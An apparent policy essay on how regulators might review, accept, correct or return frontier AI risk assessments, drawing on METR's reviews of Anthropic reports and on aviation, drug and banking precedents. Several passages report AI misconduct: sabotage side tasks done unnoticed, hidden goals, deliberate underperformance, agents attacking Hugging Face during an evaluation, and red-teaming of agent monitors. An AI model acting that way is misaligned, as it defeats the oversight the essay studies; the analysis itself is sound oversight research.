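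Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and its answers both raised and lowered METR's confidence. METR became less concerned that training tasks might reward power-seeking after Anthropic shared more results from its scans of those tasks, even though the scans had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic also disclosed problems with an experiment that tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but it also thought undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments were slightly more likely.

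Anthropic revised the report three weeks after METR began its review. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had concentrated on a single stage of training as the source of bad goals, and the other was that it had not said clearly which abilities sabotage would require. METR's objection about the model recognising tests remained. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends that readers use the review of the original (METR, 2026). That review also records the faults the report contained before an outsider checked it.

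A third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

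The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level.

Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. After the follow-up, the other 15 employees all put the chance below 50%. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue. In its previous review, before it knew about the missing answer, METR had rated Anthropic's description of the survey a minor issue.

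METR accepted the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a risky field of science. METR's updated review leaves out the miscount and one minor issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct both.

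### Declaring and justifying assumptions

In both exercises, the reviewers had to work out many of the developer's unstated assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart's declare-and-justify proposal would require the developer to state them, including that its evaluators had considered all the serious threats, that a model which fails a proxy task cannot perform the real act, and that the testers had brought out the model's full ability. Conclusions about future models would need further assumptions about how quickly abilities will grow.

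Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if tests reveal an unacceptable danger or if outside experts find that the developer has not adequately justified its assumptions. They also think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well. A regulator that applied the rule strictly might therefore have to stop work on most of the leading models. Under a milder version, the regulator would use the list of assumptions to decide what to investigate.

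METR tried something close to the milder version in its 2025 review, when it gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training. Another was that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company. Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure came to light because METR followed up on the checklist. METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

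Declaring an assumption can help reviewers even if the developer fails to justify it. DeepMind, for example, had stated its premise about stealth, so the reviewers could examine the support for it and look for counterexamples. But developers cannot declare assumptions they do not know they are making, so reviewers still have to look for those themselves.

### Grading the faults

A long list of objections is of little use to a regulator without some indication of which ones matter. METR sorts its objections into three grades according to their effect on the report's key conclusion:

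| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the key conclusion |
| Significant | Creates meaningful doubt about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion |
| Critical | Likely to affect the key conclusion |

METR also records separately whether the developer gave enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agrees with each claim. So it can agree with a conclusion while criticising the argument for it, as it did with the staff survey.

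None of the three reviews lists a critical issue, but the grades reflect what METR had learned elsewhere as well as the quality of Anthropic's argument. In the review of automated research, METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if the answers were not good enough.

A regulator that has to decide before release cannot draw on evidence from months of public use. It would do better to give each fault two grades, one based only on the developer's submission and one based on everything the regulator knows. If the first grade is critical and the second is minor, the assessment's conclusion is probably right, but the developer has not shown that it is.

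Reviewers who grade faults one by one can also miss when several moderate weaknesses together invalidate a conclusion. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR partly guarded against this by judging whether the evidence for a claim, taken together, supported it. METR found that the evidence did not strongly support the claim that the model was unable to hide bad goals.

### Evaluators inside the company

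Reviewers who work from documents and correspondence depend on the developer to know what is relevant and send it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that independent evaluators work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees who do comparable work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

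Charnock and colleagues describe two trials in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Although they spent six days on site, they did not get all the access they needed: they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

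Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators start with three subjects:

- whether monitoring catches harmful actions by AI agents inside the company, and whether staff follow up the alerts
- whether those agents can get around the limits on what they may do
- whether models remain aligned throughout their development and use

They want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but could not remove findings because they were unfavourable. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, in time, to a government body if nothing else had worked.

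The main objections to embedding evaluators are that they take up employees' time and may see trade secrets unrelated to their task or find misconduct that exposes the company to legal action. Charnock and colleagues think supervision, separate work areas, vetting and standard contracts can keep these problems manageable, and point to other industries that have managed them. For AI, the evidence that embedding works comes mainly from the two short trials.

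The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. If they follow through, the evaluators could read logs and check assumptions that the DeepMind reviewers could only question. But under the proposal, a regulator would usually see the results only through the evaluators' published reports.

### The time a review takes

The reviews took much longer than outside evaluators usually get before a release.

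| Review | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's scheming case | Six, one day a week | Three months |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | A small METR team | 69 days to publication |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | A small METR team | 29 days to publication |
| Anthropic's section on automated research | A small METR team | 63 days to publication |
| Anthropic's agent monitoring, from inside | One METR employee | Three weeks |
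| The Hugging Face attack, from inside OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site |

The DeepMind review took roughly 78 person-days. Doing the same work in the four days that SecureBio had with Astra would require about 20 people working full time, and they would still have to wait for the developer's answers. Even the 20 business days mentioned in AEF-1 are only about the length of METR's fastest full review of a risk report.

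METR's reviews of Anthropic came too late to inform the original releases. METR says it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Outside review is also optional in some cases. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

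Reviewers can examine the definition of harm, the list of threats, the intended users, the assumptions and the test plan while the developer is still training the model. In the final days before release, they would only need to compare the results with the plan, read a sample of the logs, and repeat the tests that matter most to the conclusion. A team that first saw the assessment four days before release would probably have time for little more than checking that it was complete and understanding its claims.

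## Accepting an assessment, with or without conditions

A regulator will normally accept an assessment if it finds no serious fault or runs out of time to look for one. It can issue a decision that gives written reasons, restricts the acceptance to certain versions or uses of the model, requires extra safeguards, or combines these. It can also accept the assessment by staying silent until a deadline passes, in which case it gives no reasons and imposes no restrictions or safeguards.

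### Reasons and restrictions

In a reasoned acceptance, the regulator states which claim it accepts, what evidence it relied on, and which faults it considered too small to matter. The imagined model, for example, failed a simulated network attack ten times with a tenth of the customers' computing budget. The regulator could easily justify accepting the ten failures as a test result. It would struggle to justify accepting that the risk is low, because it would have to explain why a larger budget would not help the model succeed. Having to give reasons might therefore expose the fault even if the reviewers had missed it.

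The regulator could instead accept the assessment only for a particular model version, use or period. If customers get no more than the tested budget, the developer doesn't need to provide evidence about larger budgets. But the limit would have to cover a whole attack, because customers could otherwise save the model's progress and continue in a new session or from another account. The restriction also doesn't make up for the small number of attempts.

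An expiry date deals with changes in how people use the model. Users find better prompts and build better tools after a release, so a test result that was accurate at first can understate the model's ability six months later.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation based mainly on aircraft certification, would routinely restrict how approved models are used. While a model was in training, the regulator would list what the developer had to show, and the developer would plan experiments to show it. If the results were good enough, the developer would receive a "deployment card" with the legal conditions for using the model, along with instructions for keeping it safe and secure after release.

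### Requiring safeguards

The regulator in the imagined case could allow a release at the full budget if the developer blocks requests that look like attacks, monitors accounts that use a lot of computing, and repeats the test at the full budget within a month. Blocking and monitoring would then have to protect the public if the finding of low risk is wrong. If nobody has tested these safeguards, the decision would still depend on an untested claim, now about the safeguards instead of the model's ability.

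These conditions would not work if the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone could then run a copy without the filters or the budget limit, and the developer could not withdraw it.

The regulator also has to decide what happens if the developer doesn't meet a condition. It is safer for the acceptance to lapse automatically than to continue until the regulator intervenes, since a busy regulator may not notice that the developer never submitted a required repeat test.

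### Silence and the drug-trial rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can accept a company's application to test a new drug on people by not objecting to it. Under the federal regulations published on eCFR, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend a trial. The FDA can also let the trial begin sooner.

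The FDA can put an early trial on hold if it would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. It can put a later trial on hold for the same reasons, or because the design is clearly too poor to meet the trial's objectives. The FDA's comments are advisory unless they come with a hold. If AI regulation worked the same way, a regulator that asked about the missing token budget but ordered no hold would still have accepted the 0-of-10 assessment on day 30.

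Once the FDA has put a trial on hold, the trial cannot go ahead until the FDA gives permission. The agency has 30 days to answer a company that has responded to all its objections, but the hold stays in place even if the agency misses that deadline. A company also cannot treat the FDA's silence as permission for a trial that involves an exception from informed consent. These trials need the FDA's prior written authorisation, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

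When commenters objected that holds could take effect before a company had appealed, the FDA replied that its procedures suited a process that gives reviewers little time to decide. People reviewing AI safety evaluations would be under similar pressure. METR's fastest full review of an Anthropic risk report took 29 days, so a 30-day limit would leave almost no margin, and if several submissions arrived in the same month, some could take effect unread. A regulator could reduce this risk by starting the 30 days only when the document is complete.

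A drug trial also exposes far fewer people than a product on general sale. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug before it went on sale. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and let the FDA require clinical trials for safety and effectiveness. The public release of an AI model is closer to a drug sale than to a trial, because it can reach millions of people at once. Treating a regulator's silence as acceptance is easier to defend for a small release that the developer can reverse.

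### What acceptance commits the regulator to

A regulator may vouch for a finding or simply not object to it. To vouch for the claim that a model poses little cyber risk, it would first need to check the claim, probably by reading logs or repeating tests. Raising no objection means only that it found no sufficient reason to intervene. Developers have an incentive to advertise either decision as official approval, so the regulator should state which it has made. Similarly, signing the EU's code of practice can help a developer show that it complies with the law, but it does not mean that the AI Office vouches for each of the developer's findings.

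How acceptance affects liability depends largely on the law that authorises it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a medical device barred an injured patient's claims under state law, because the device statute rules out state requirements that differ from the federal ones. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court held that the FDA's approval of a drug's label did not bar a patient's claim that the warning was inadequate.

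If an AI law did not specify the legal effect of a regulator's acceptance, a developer could offer the acceptance in court as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. That evidence would be weak if the regulator had accepted the assessment by not responding, because perhaps nobody had read it, or if the developer had left out the token budget used in testing. If the regulator had accepted the assessment only for the tested budget, the developer could not rely on that acceptance after an attack that used ten times as much computing.

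### Reopening an acceptance

An acceptance rests on what the regulator knew about a particular model at a particular time. Three developments in particular should reopen it:

- **A new version.** Further training can add abilities, and so can new tools or a larger computing budget for the same model. A correction to the model's spelling would not need a new review.
- **An incident.** If a customer used the model to break into a company's network, the regulator would have evidence that no simulated test can provide.
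- **Stronger elicitation.** If outside researchers got the model to complete the simulated attack with better prompts, the ten failures would no longer support a claim of low risk, even though the model itself had not changed.

The regulator should list these grounds when it accepts the assessment, so that the developer knows what it must report. The drug regulations also allow the FDA to end a trial if the company made an untrue statement or omitted required information that mattered. The FDA normally gives the company 30 days to explain or correct a problem before ending a trial, but it must act at once if there is an immediate and substantial danger to health. An AI regulator could similarly restrict a model after a serious incident and decide later whether to withdraw its acceptance.

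### The Boeing 737 MAX

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, it accepted Boeing's safety work without understanding it. The FAA certified the aircraft as an update of a 1967 design. Boeing had added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to compensate for the effect of larger engines on the aircraft's handling. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

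The FAA lets employees of manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team that the FAA convened, reports in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX project's certification plans to Boeing and later delegated more. The FAA initially kept the system safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA handed final approval of MCAS back to Boeing late in the process. By 2016, Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87% of the certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

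Boeing had created MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, but extended it to low speeds during flight testing because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. The extension made MCAS much more aggressive, but Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe it. The transport department's inspector general concluded that Boeing had not told the FAA about the scope and potential safety effects of its changes, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020).

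The FAA therefore did not independently re-examine the assumptions behind the more powerful system, including the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only 1.08 degrees before the pilots responded. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance, and the international team found no studies to support it. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share the simulator finding with the FAA and was not required to.

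A calculation in the safety assessment also deserved a second look. MCAS had to meet a limit of one in ten million for failures that Boeing classed as hazardous. The assessment counted only a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The system itself could therefore fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The international team said this was not a standard industry approach.

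In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns within the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the agency. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. However, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The international team believed that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

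Part of the fault lay in the Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer updating an aircraft leave unaffected parts out of the new assessment. The international team thought the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a developer relied on last year's tests for a series of supposedly minor updates.

The FAA was also too hesitant to reconsider its acceptance. Nine days after the first crash, it ordered changes to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) says that the agency then set up an independent team of aircraft safety, system and flight test experts to evaluate the redesigned software.

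Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The Act kept delegation, but the FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf. For critical design features, the FAA must also check the assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates the review of a safety assessment. In June 2026, the inspector general's office still listed its recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule as open.

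### The case for deference

The FAA could not have redone all of Boeing's work. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that acted for the agency, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 people, including 24 engineers. That left about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The international team noted that most aviation authorities delegate and gain expertise by doing so. It believed that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. The US system had also produced an excellent safety record, with one airline passenger death in more than ten years.

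AI regulators would have similar staffing problems. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied auditing in nine high-risk industries and estimated that public bodies in the EU or US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. Public auditors are more independent than private firms, but they can be slower and less flexible. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the model tests most critical to safety, and leave audits of company governance and security mainly to private firms under public oversight. Their study describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure which division prevents the most harm.

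Developers also know their models better than a regulator does, but that knowledge helps only if it reaches the regulator. At Boeing, employees acting for the FAA had to try to resolve difficulties inside the company before involving the agency's experts, and the international team found signs that these employees worked under undue pressure. Deference would be safer if such employees could speak to the regulator directly without risking their jobs.

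Delaying a safe model also does harm, because customers go without it, including security teams that could use it to find and repair weaknesses. *Certified Safe* lists keeping the regulatory burden low among the five main challenges for its proposal. But a mistaken acceptance can also cause delay, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, which airlines still could not fly 18 months after the FAA grounded it.

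A regulator with few staff can reasonably accept routine findings on the developer's word if it reviews the claims that are new or that could overturn the conclusion. The FAA at first did roughly this, retaining review of the safety documents for Boeing's MCAS software. It then delegated that review to Boeing and had no reliable way of learning that the system described in the documents had changed.

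## Correcting an assessment

A regulator that finds a fault in an assessment may be able to correct it without waiting for the developer to redo the work. The correction can be as small as fixing a wrong sum or as large as changing the conclusion about how dangerous the model is. Larger corrections require more data and skill, and they give the developer more to dispute.

### What a regulator can change

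Correcting a calculation is the least intrusive change. Suppose the report on the imagined model put its true success rate below 10% because it had failed ten times in a row. The 95% upper limit is 26%, which anyone who knows the number of attempts and basic statistics can work out. The regulator could correct the figure and tell the developer at the same time, because there is little to dispute.

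To change a scoring rule, the regulator needs the record of each attempt and someone who can judge what the score is meant to measure. The developer counted an attempt as a success only if the model completed the whole attack. If the regulator is worried that the model could help a skilled criminal, who could finish the attack by hand, attempts that got most of the way might count too. Such choices can greatly affect the result, as they did for METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The developer should be able to reply before the change, since it may have had a good reason for its rule. If they still disagree, the regulator can publish both scores.

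A regulator can also change the stated confidence in the scores without changing the scores themselves. In the imagined case, it would add that the model might succeed up to 26% of the time at the tested budget and that the report contains no evidence about the larger budget customers get. The regulator doesn't need access to the model to do this, but it does need staff who know which untested conditions matter. The developer should again reply first, because it may have unreported runs that would narrow the uncertainty.

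Replacing a test result requires much more, because the regulator needs everything required to rerun the test, including the model and engineers who can make the test work. The regulator can also set up the test wrongly, as OpenAI did with HealthBench, so the developer should see the settings and logs before the new result becomes final.

Changing the overall conclusion is the most intrusive correction. To do this, the regulator also has to know who will use the model, what its safeguards stop, and how real attackers work. The developer's case for a hearing is strongest here, because the new conclusion may determine whether it can sell the model. If the danger is urgent and the law allows it, the regulator could restrict the model first and hold the hearing afterwards.

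### Rerunning the imagined test

Suppose the regulator repeats the network attack with the full computing budget. If customers get 100 million tokens per attempt, the amount the UK institute gave Claude Mythos Preview, ten attempts could use up to a billion tokens. In this example, the model completes the attack in 3 of the 10 attempts.

The regulator might want to write that the larger budget caused the three successes, but the two series don't establish that. If the budget made no difference and three of the 20 attempts were going to succeed anyway, all three would fall in the second series about 11% of the time:

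C(10,3) / C(20,3) = 120 / 1,140 ≈ 0.105

The regulator doesn't have to determine the cause. The firm judged the risk to be low because the model had failed to complete the attack, but the model has now completed it three times under the conditions customers will have.

The corrected conclusion might read: "With the budget available to customers, the model completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts (95% interval 7% to 65%). The evidence does not support a finding of low risk." The original ten failures should stay in the document, labelled with the smaller budget, because they are still valid.

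The regulator would need more evidence to write that the risk is high. A simulated network may lack the defenders that a real company has, and the model's safeguards might block most customers who tried such an attack. If the rerun had produced another 0 of 10, the regulator could have replaced "unknown" with an upper limit of 26% on the success rate at the full budget, which is still far from showing that the model can't carry out the attack.

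### Who answers for the corrected document

A corrected assessment contains findings by both the developer and the regulator. Under the Australian tribunal's rule, the corrected finding would count as the developer's own, even if the developer rejected it. US environmental law, by contrast, makes the public authority responsible for a document that a private company wrote.

Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Since 2023, the law has required agencies to let a project's sponsor prepare the study under agency supervision. Section 4336a of *The Public Health and Welfare*, in the U.S. Code, requires the lead agency to evaluate the study independently and take responsibility for its contents.

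The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), in force since February 2026, allow the department's bureaus to ask for more information, revise an applicant's methods, or decline to use the applicant's study at any time. The official in charge is responsible for the study's accuracy, scope and content, and must approve it before the bureau uses it. If the bureau lacks the expertise to check the analysis, it can turn to another bureau or agency. The applicant may not write the decision itself.

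The applicant must also hand over all the supporting studies and data, certify that they are complete, and disclose any financial interest in the outcome. A contractor hired by the bureau must declare that it has no such interest. Under the rule, an applicant can thus be biased, and the bureau's evaluation is meant to compensate.

That evaluation may get little outside scrutiny. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* notes that the department's 2025 guidance limits opportunities for public comment and makes publishing draft environmental impact statements optional. An official can sign for a study without examining it closely, and outsiders will have fewer chances to notice.

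The law also gives agencies one year for a shorter assessment and two for a full impact statement, far more time than AI regulators are likely to have. A regulator with a few weeks could not honestly take responsibility for everything in a developer's submission. Dividing responsibility for the document would be more realistic. The developer would answer for its own results and the completeness of its records, and the regulator would answer for every figure and conclusion it replaced. The document would show who is responsible for each part, and the developer could attach its objections.

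The developer should answer for errors in the regulator's finding caused by data the developer withheld, and the regulator should answer for errors caused by running the test badly. Either way, the developer should remain responsible for the model's safety after the correction. If it knows the regulator's new figure is too low, it shouldn't be able to rely on that figure.

### The Federal Reserve's bank tests

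Every year, the US Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks, those with at least $100 billion in assets, would lose in a hypothetical recession. It uses the result to help set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital the bank must hold against losses, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

A bank that disputes its preliminary buffer must explain in detail why the Fed should reconsider, and the Board then makes its own assessment of the request (Federal Reserve, 2025). Morgan Stanley received a preliminary buffer of 5.1% in June 2025 and asked for reconsideration. Three months later, the Federal Reserve lowered the buffer to 4.3% (*Response to request for reconsideration*, 2025). Banking Dive reported that the Board had decided its loss estimate for one of the bank's loan portfolios was too conservative. The year before, Goldman Sachs had won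 a reduction from 6.4% to 6.2% (Federal Reserve, *Response to request for reconsideration*, 2024). Eight other banks' requests had failed since 2020, according to Banking Dive.

Morgan Stanley's objection also changed the test for other banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) describes two model changes for 2026 that match the Board's decision on the bank's request. One lowers the assumed losses on loans like those in the disputed portfolio. The other excludes highly rated governments when the Fed picks the trading partner whose default would hurt a bank most. An AI regulator that heard objections to its reruns could similarly find faults in its own test and fix them for every developer.

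In September 2020, the Federal Reserve (2020) announced that it had miscalculated loss rates on certain investments and overestimated the losses of five banks. It published corrected results and revised the capital requirements of two of the banks.

In all three cases, the Fed had made a bank look riskier than it was. The Fed found the 2020 error itself, but a bank has no reason to ask for reconsideration when an error makes it look safer. AI developers would have no reason to either. A right of reply would help catch corrections that exaggerate a model's danger, but someone other than the developer would have to look for those that understate it.

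The Fed is now opening its methods to more outside comment. In February 2026, it kept existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public feedback on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that on 30 September the Board voted 6 to 1 to seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to 鲍's Chinese-language news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Industry groups had sued the Fed in December 2024 for more transparency. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient.

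If a regulator published its hacking tasks so that developers could check them, the solutions could end up in the training data of later models, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The regulator could instead publish its methods and scoring rules, and show a developer only the logs of the disputed runs.

The Fed also has an easier job than an AI regulator. It runs similar tests on many banks every year, and the result is a number that it can adjust by a fraction of a percentage point. An AI regulator may have to decide whether an argument about the danger of a single new model is sound, with few comparable cases.

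### An experiment in overruling

A reviewer allowed to correct mistakes can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measured how often two small, openly available language models did this. Each model reviewed proposed choices in 96 policy tasks, each with seven options. Among the options that protected one particular participant, the best was the one closest to what all the participants wanted.

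When the reviewer's recommendation was always final, the two reviewer models, Qwen and Mistral, each replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Ali then applied a stricter rule to the same reviews, under which a recommendation took effect only if the reviewer had correctly shown that the proposal broke the protection and that the replacement didn't. Under this rule, no correct proposal changed, and the reviewers perfectly fixed as many violations as before. The rule also blocked some improvements, but only two by Qwen and six by Mistral.

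The stricter rule cost much more in a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects. With full power to overrule, Qwen spoiled 59.4% of the correct proposals but found the best option for 51.0% of those that were acceptable and could be better. If c is the share of acceptable proposals that are already correct, the harm outweighs the benefit when:

0.594c > 0.510(1 − c), or c > 0.46

For Mistral, the threshold was 68%. Whether a reviewer should have broad power therefore depended partly on how often the original answer was right, which is unknown for AI safety assessments.

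Ali also gave the reviewers explicit options to keep a proposal, replace it or escalate it. In 48 tasks with a correct proposal, Qwen kept every proposal and Mistral replaced every one. Neither model ever escalated a proposal.

These results show very little about human regulators. Ali tested no people, and the models chose from short tables in which one answer was provably best. A human official can question the developer, rerun a test, or admit to not knowing. The experiment is more relevant to a regulator that uses language models to check assessments, though larger models may behave differently. The experiment's stricter rule is still a sensible precaution for people. A regulator should overrule a finding only if it can show what is wrong and why the replacement is better, as the rerun does in the imagined case.

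### Supplying reasons the developer never gave

A regulator may be wrong to write its own answer into someone else's assessment, even if that answer is correct. US administrative law has a related rule, the Chenery doctrine, under which a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave.

The rule comes from a dispute over a utility holding company whose managers had bought shares during its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the earlier court decisions the Commission had relied on did not support its order. The Commission's lawyers offered a better argument based on the Commission's expertise, but the Court would not uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not used. It sent the case back to the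 Commission, which reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

By the same objection, an AI regulator should not repair a developer's argument by writing a new one. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research based on other evidence, and explained its reasons in a separate review. If a regulator had put those reasons into Anthropic's report, readers might have thought Anthropic had made a sound case. Anthropic's staff might also have struggled to update an argument they hadn't developed.

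But courts and safety regulators have different jobs. The Chenery rule stops judges from making a decision that Congress gave to an agency. No legislature has given AI developers a similar right to decide how much danger the public should accept, and a safety regulator has its own duty to protect people. It may also have technical staff that a court lacks. If the regulator reruns an evaluation and finds that a model can carry out an attack, it shouldn't have to wait for the developer's agreement to say so.

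That reply is persuasive when a correction makes an assessment less reassuring. It is much weaker when the regulator supplies new reasons for a poorly supported finding of low risk, because the developer could then release a model without having made an adequate case for its safety. The developer should have to write that case itself.

If a developer challenged a US regulator's correction in court, the Chenery rule would also apply. The court would judge the correction only on the reasons the regulator gave when it made the change, and the regulator's lawyers could not defend it with new reasons later. The regulator should therefore record the settings and logs of its rerun, its answer to the developer's objections and its reasons for the new conclusion before it issues the corrected document.

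## Returning an assessment for reconsideration

When a regulator returns an assessment, the developer has to do the missing work and is responsible for the new conclusion. The developer can fix the assessment only if the regulator explains what is wrong with it. Someone also has to decide whether people may use the model in the meantime.

### What a return order must contain

The order should name each fault and explain how it could change the conclusion. A developer can act on "the evaluation gave the model a tenth of the tokens that customers will get", but not on "the evaluation is not robust".

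In bank regulation, for example, large US banks must write "living wills", plans for closing the bank through bankruptcy without wider damage. In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sent five of these plans back. The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* distinguishes deficiencies, which could undermine a plan's feasibility, from shortcomings, which only raise questions about it. Banks had until October 2016 to fix deficiencies but could address shortcomings in their next full plan, due in July 2017. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer address minor faults in the assessment of its next model.

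The order must also describe the work required. In their letter to JPMorgan Chase, published by the Federal Reserve (2016), regulators objected that the bank had forecast daily cash flows for only the first seven and last four days of the period leading up to bankruptcy, and for three days after it. They asked for each important subsidiary's peak daily funding needs over the whole period until the subsidiary was stable. They also required the bank to compare the old and new results of a related model and explain what it had changed.

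An order can let the recipient choose the remedy. Bank of New York Mellon could either resolve three concerns about its strategy or present a different strategy. In the imagined case of the model that scored 0 of 10 when tested with a tenth of the customers' budget, the developer might prefer to cut the customers' budget rather than repeat the test.

The developer's deadline should depend on the work required, since rerunning a test may take days and rethinking a list of threats may take months. The regulator also needs a deadline for replying, or the developer could finish on time and still wait indefinitely.

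The order should also specify who redoes the work. The original evaluator can usually start sooner because it already has the simulated network and the tools. Keeping it is reasonable if it made an honest mistake or if the developer set the budget. If the evaluator misreported results or lacked the necessary skill, another firm should do the work, and the regulator should approve that firm so that the developer can't pick the most lenient one.

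Finally, the order should state how the model may be used while the developer reconsiders the assessment. The regulator could forbid release, allow it with restrictions, or let a model already on sale stay on sale. It can enforce a ban only if it has the power to stop a release. The order should also cover internal use, because a developer that can't sell a model may still use it on its own systems. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, among the main challenges for its approval scheme. The retest may also need stricter isolation than the first test, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

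### Refusing a file, returning part of it, or rejecting it all

A regulator can refuse an incomplete file without judging the evidence in it. Under the EU's chemicals law, REACH, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has three weeks to check that a company's safety file contains the required items. This check is a separate first step and does not cover the quality of the data.

In the imagined case, the report omitted the token budget, so the regulator could refuse it within a day. The developer might then add one line giving the budget and resubmit the report. The report would be complete, but its conclusion would still lack support, so the regulator would have to return the conclusion for reconsideration.

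Returning only the faulty part saves time. The bank regulators, for example, asked for what the Federal Reserve calls a "targeted submission", which covers only the deficiencies. But the regulator has to check whether other parts depend on the faulty one. If the developer chose weak safeguards because it thought the cyber risk was low, the section on safeguards should go back as well.

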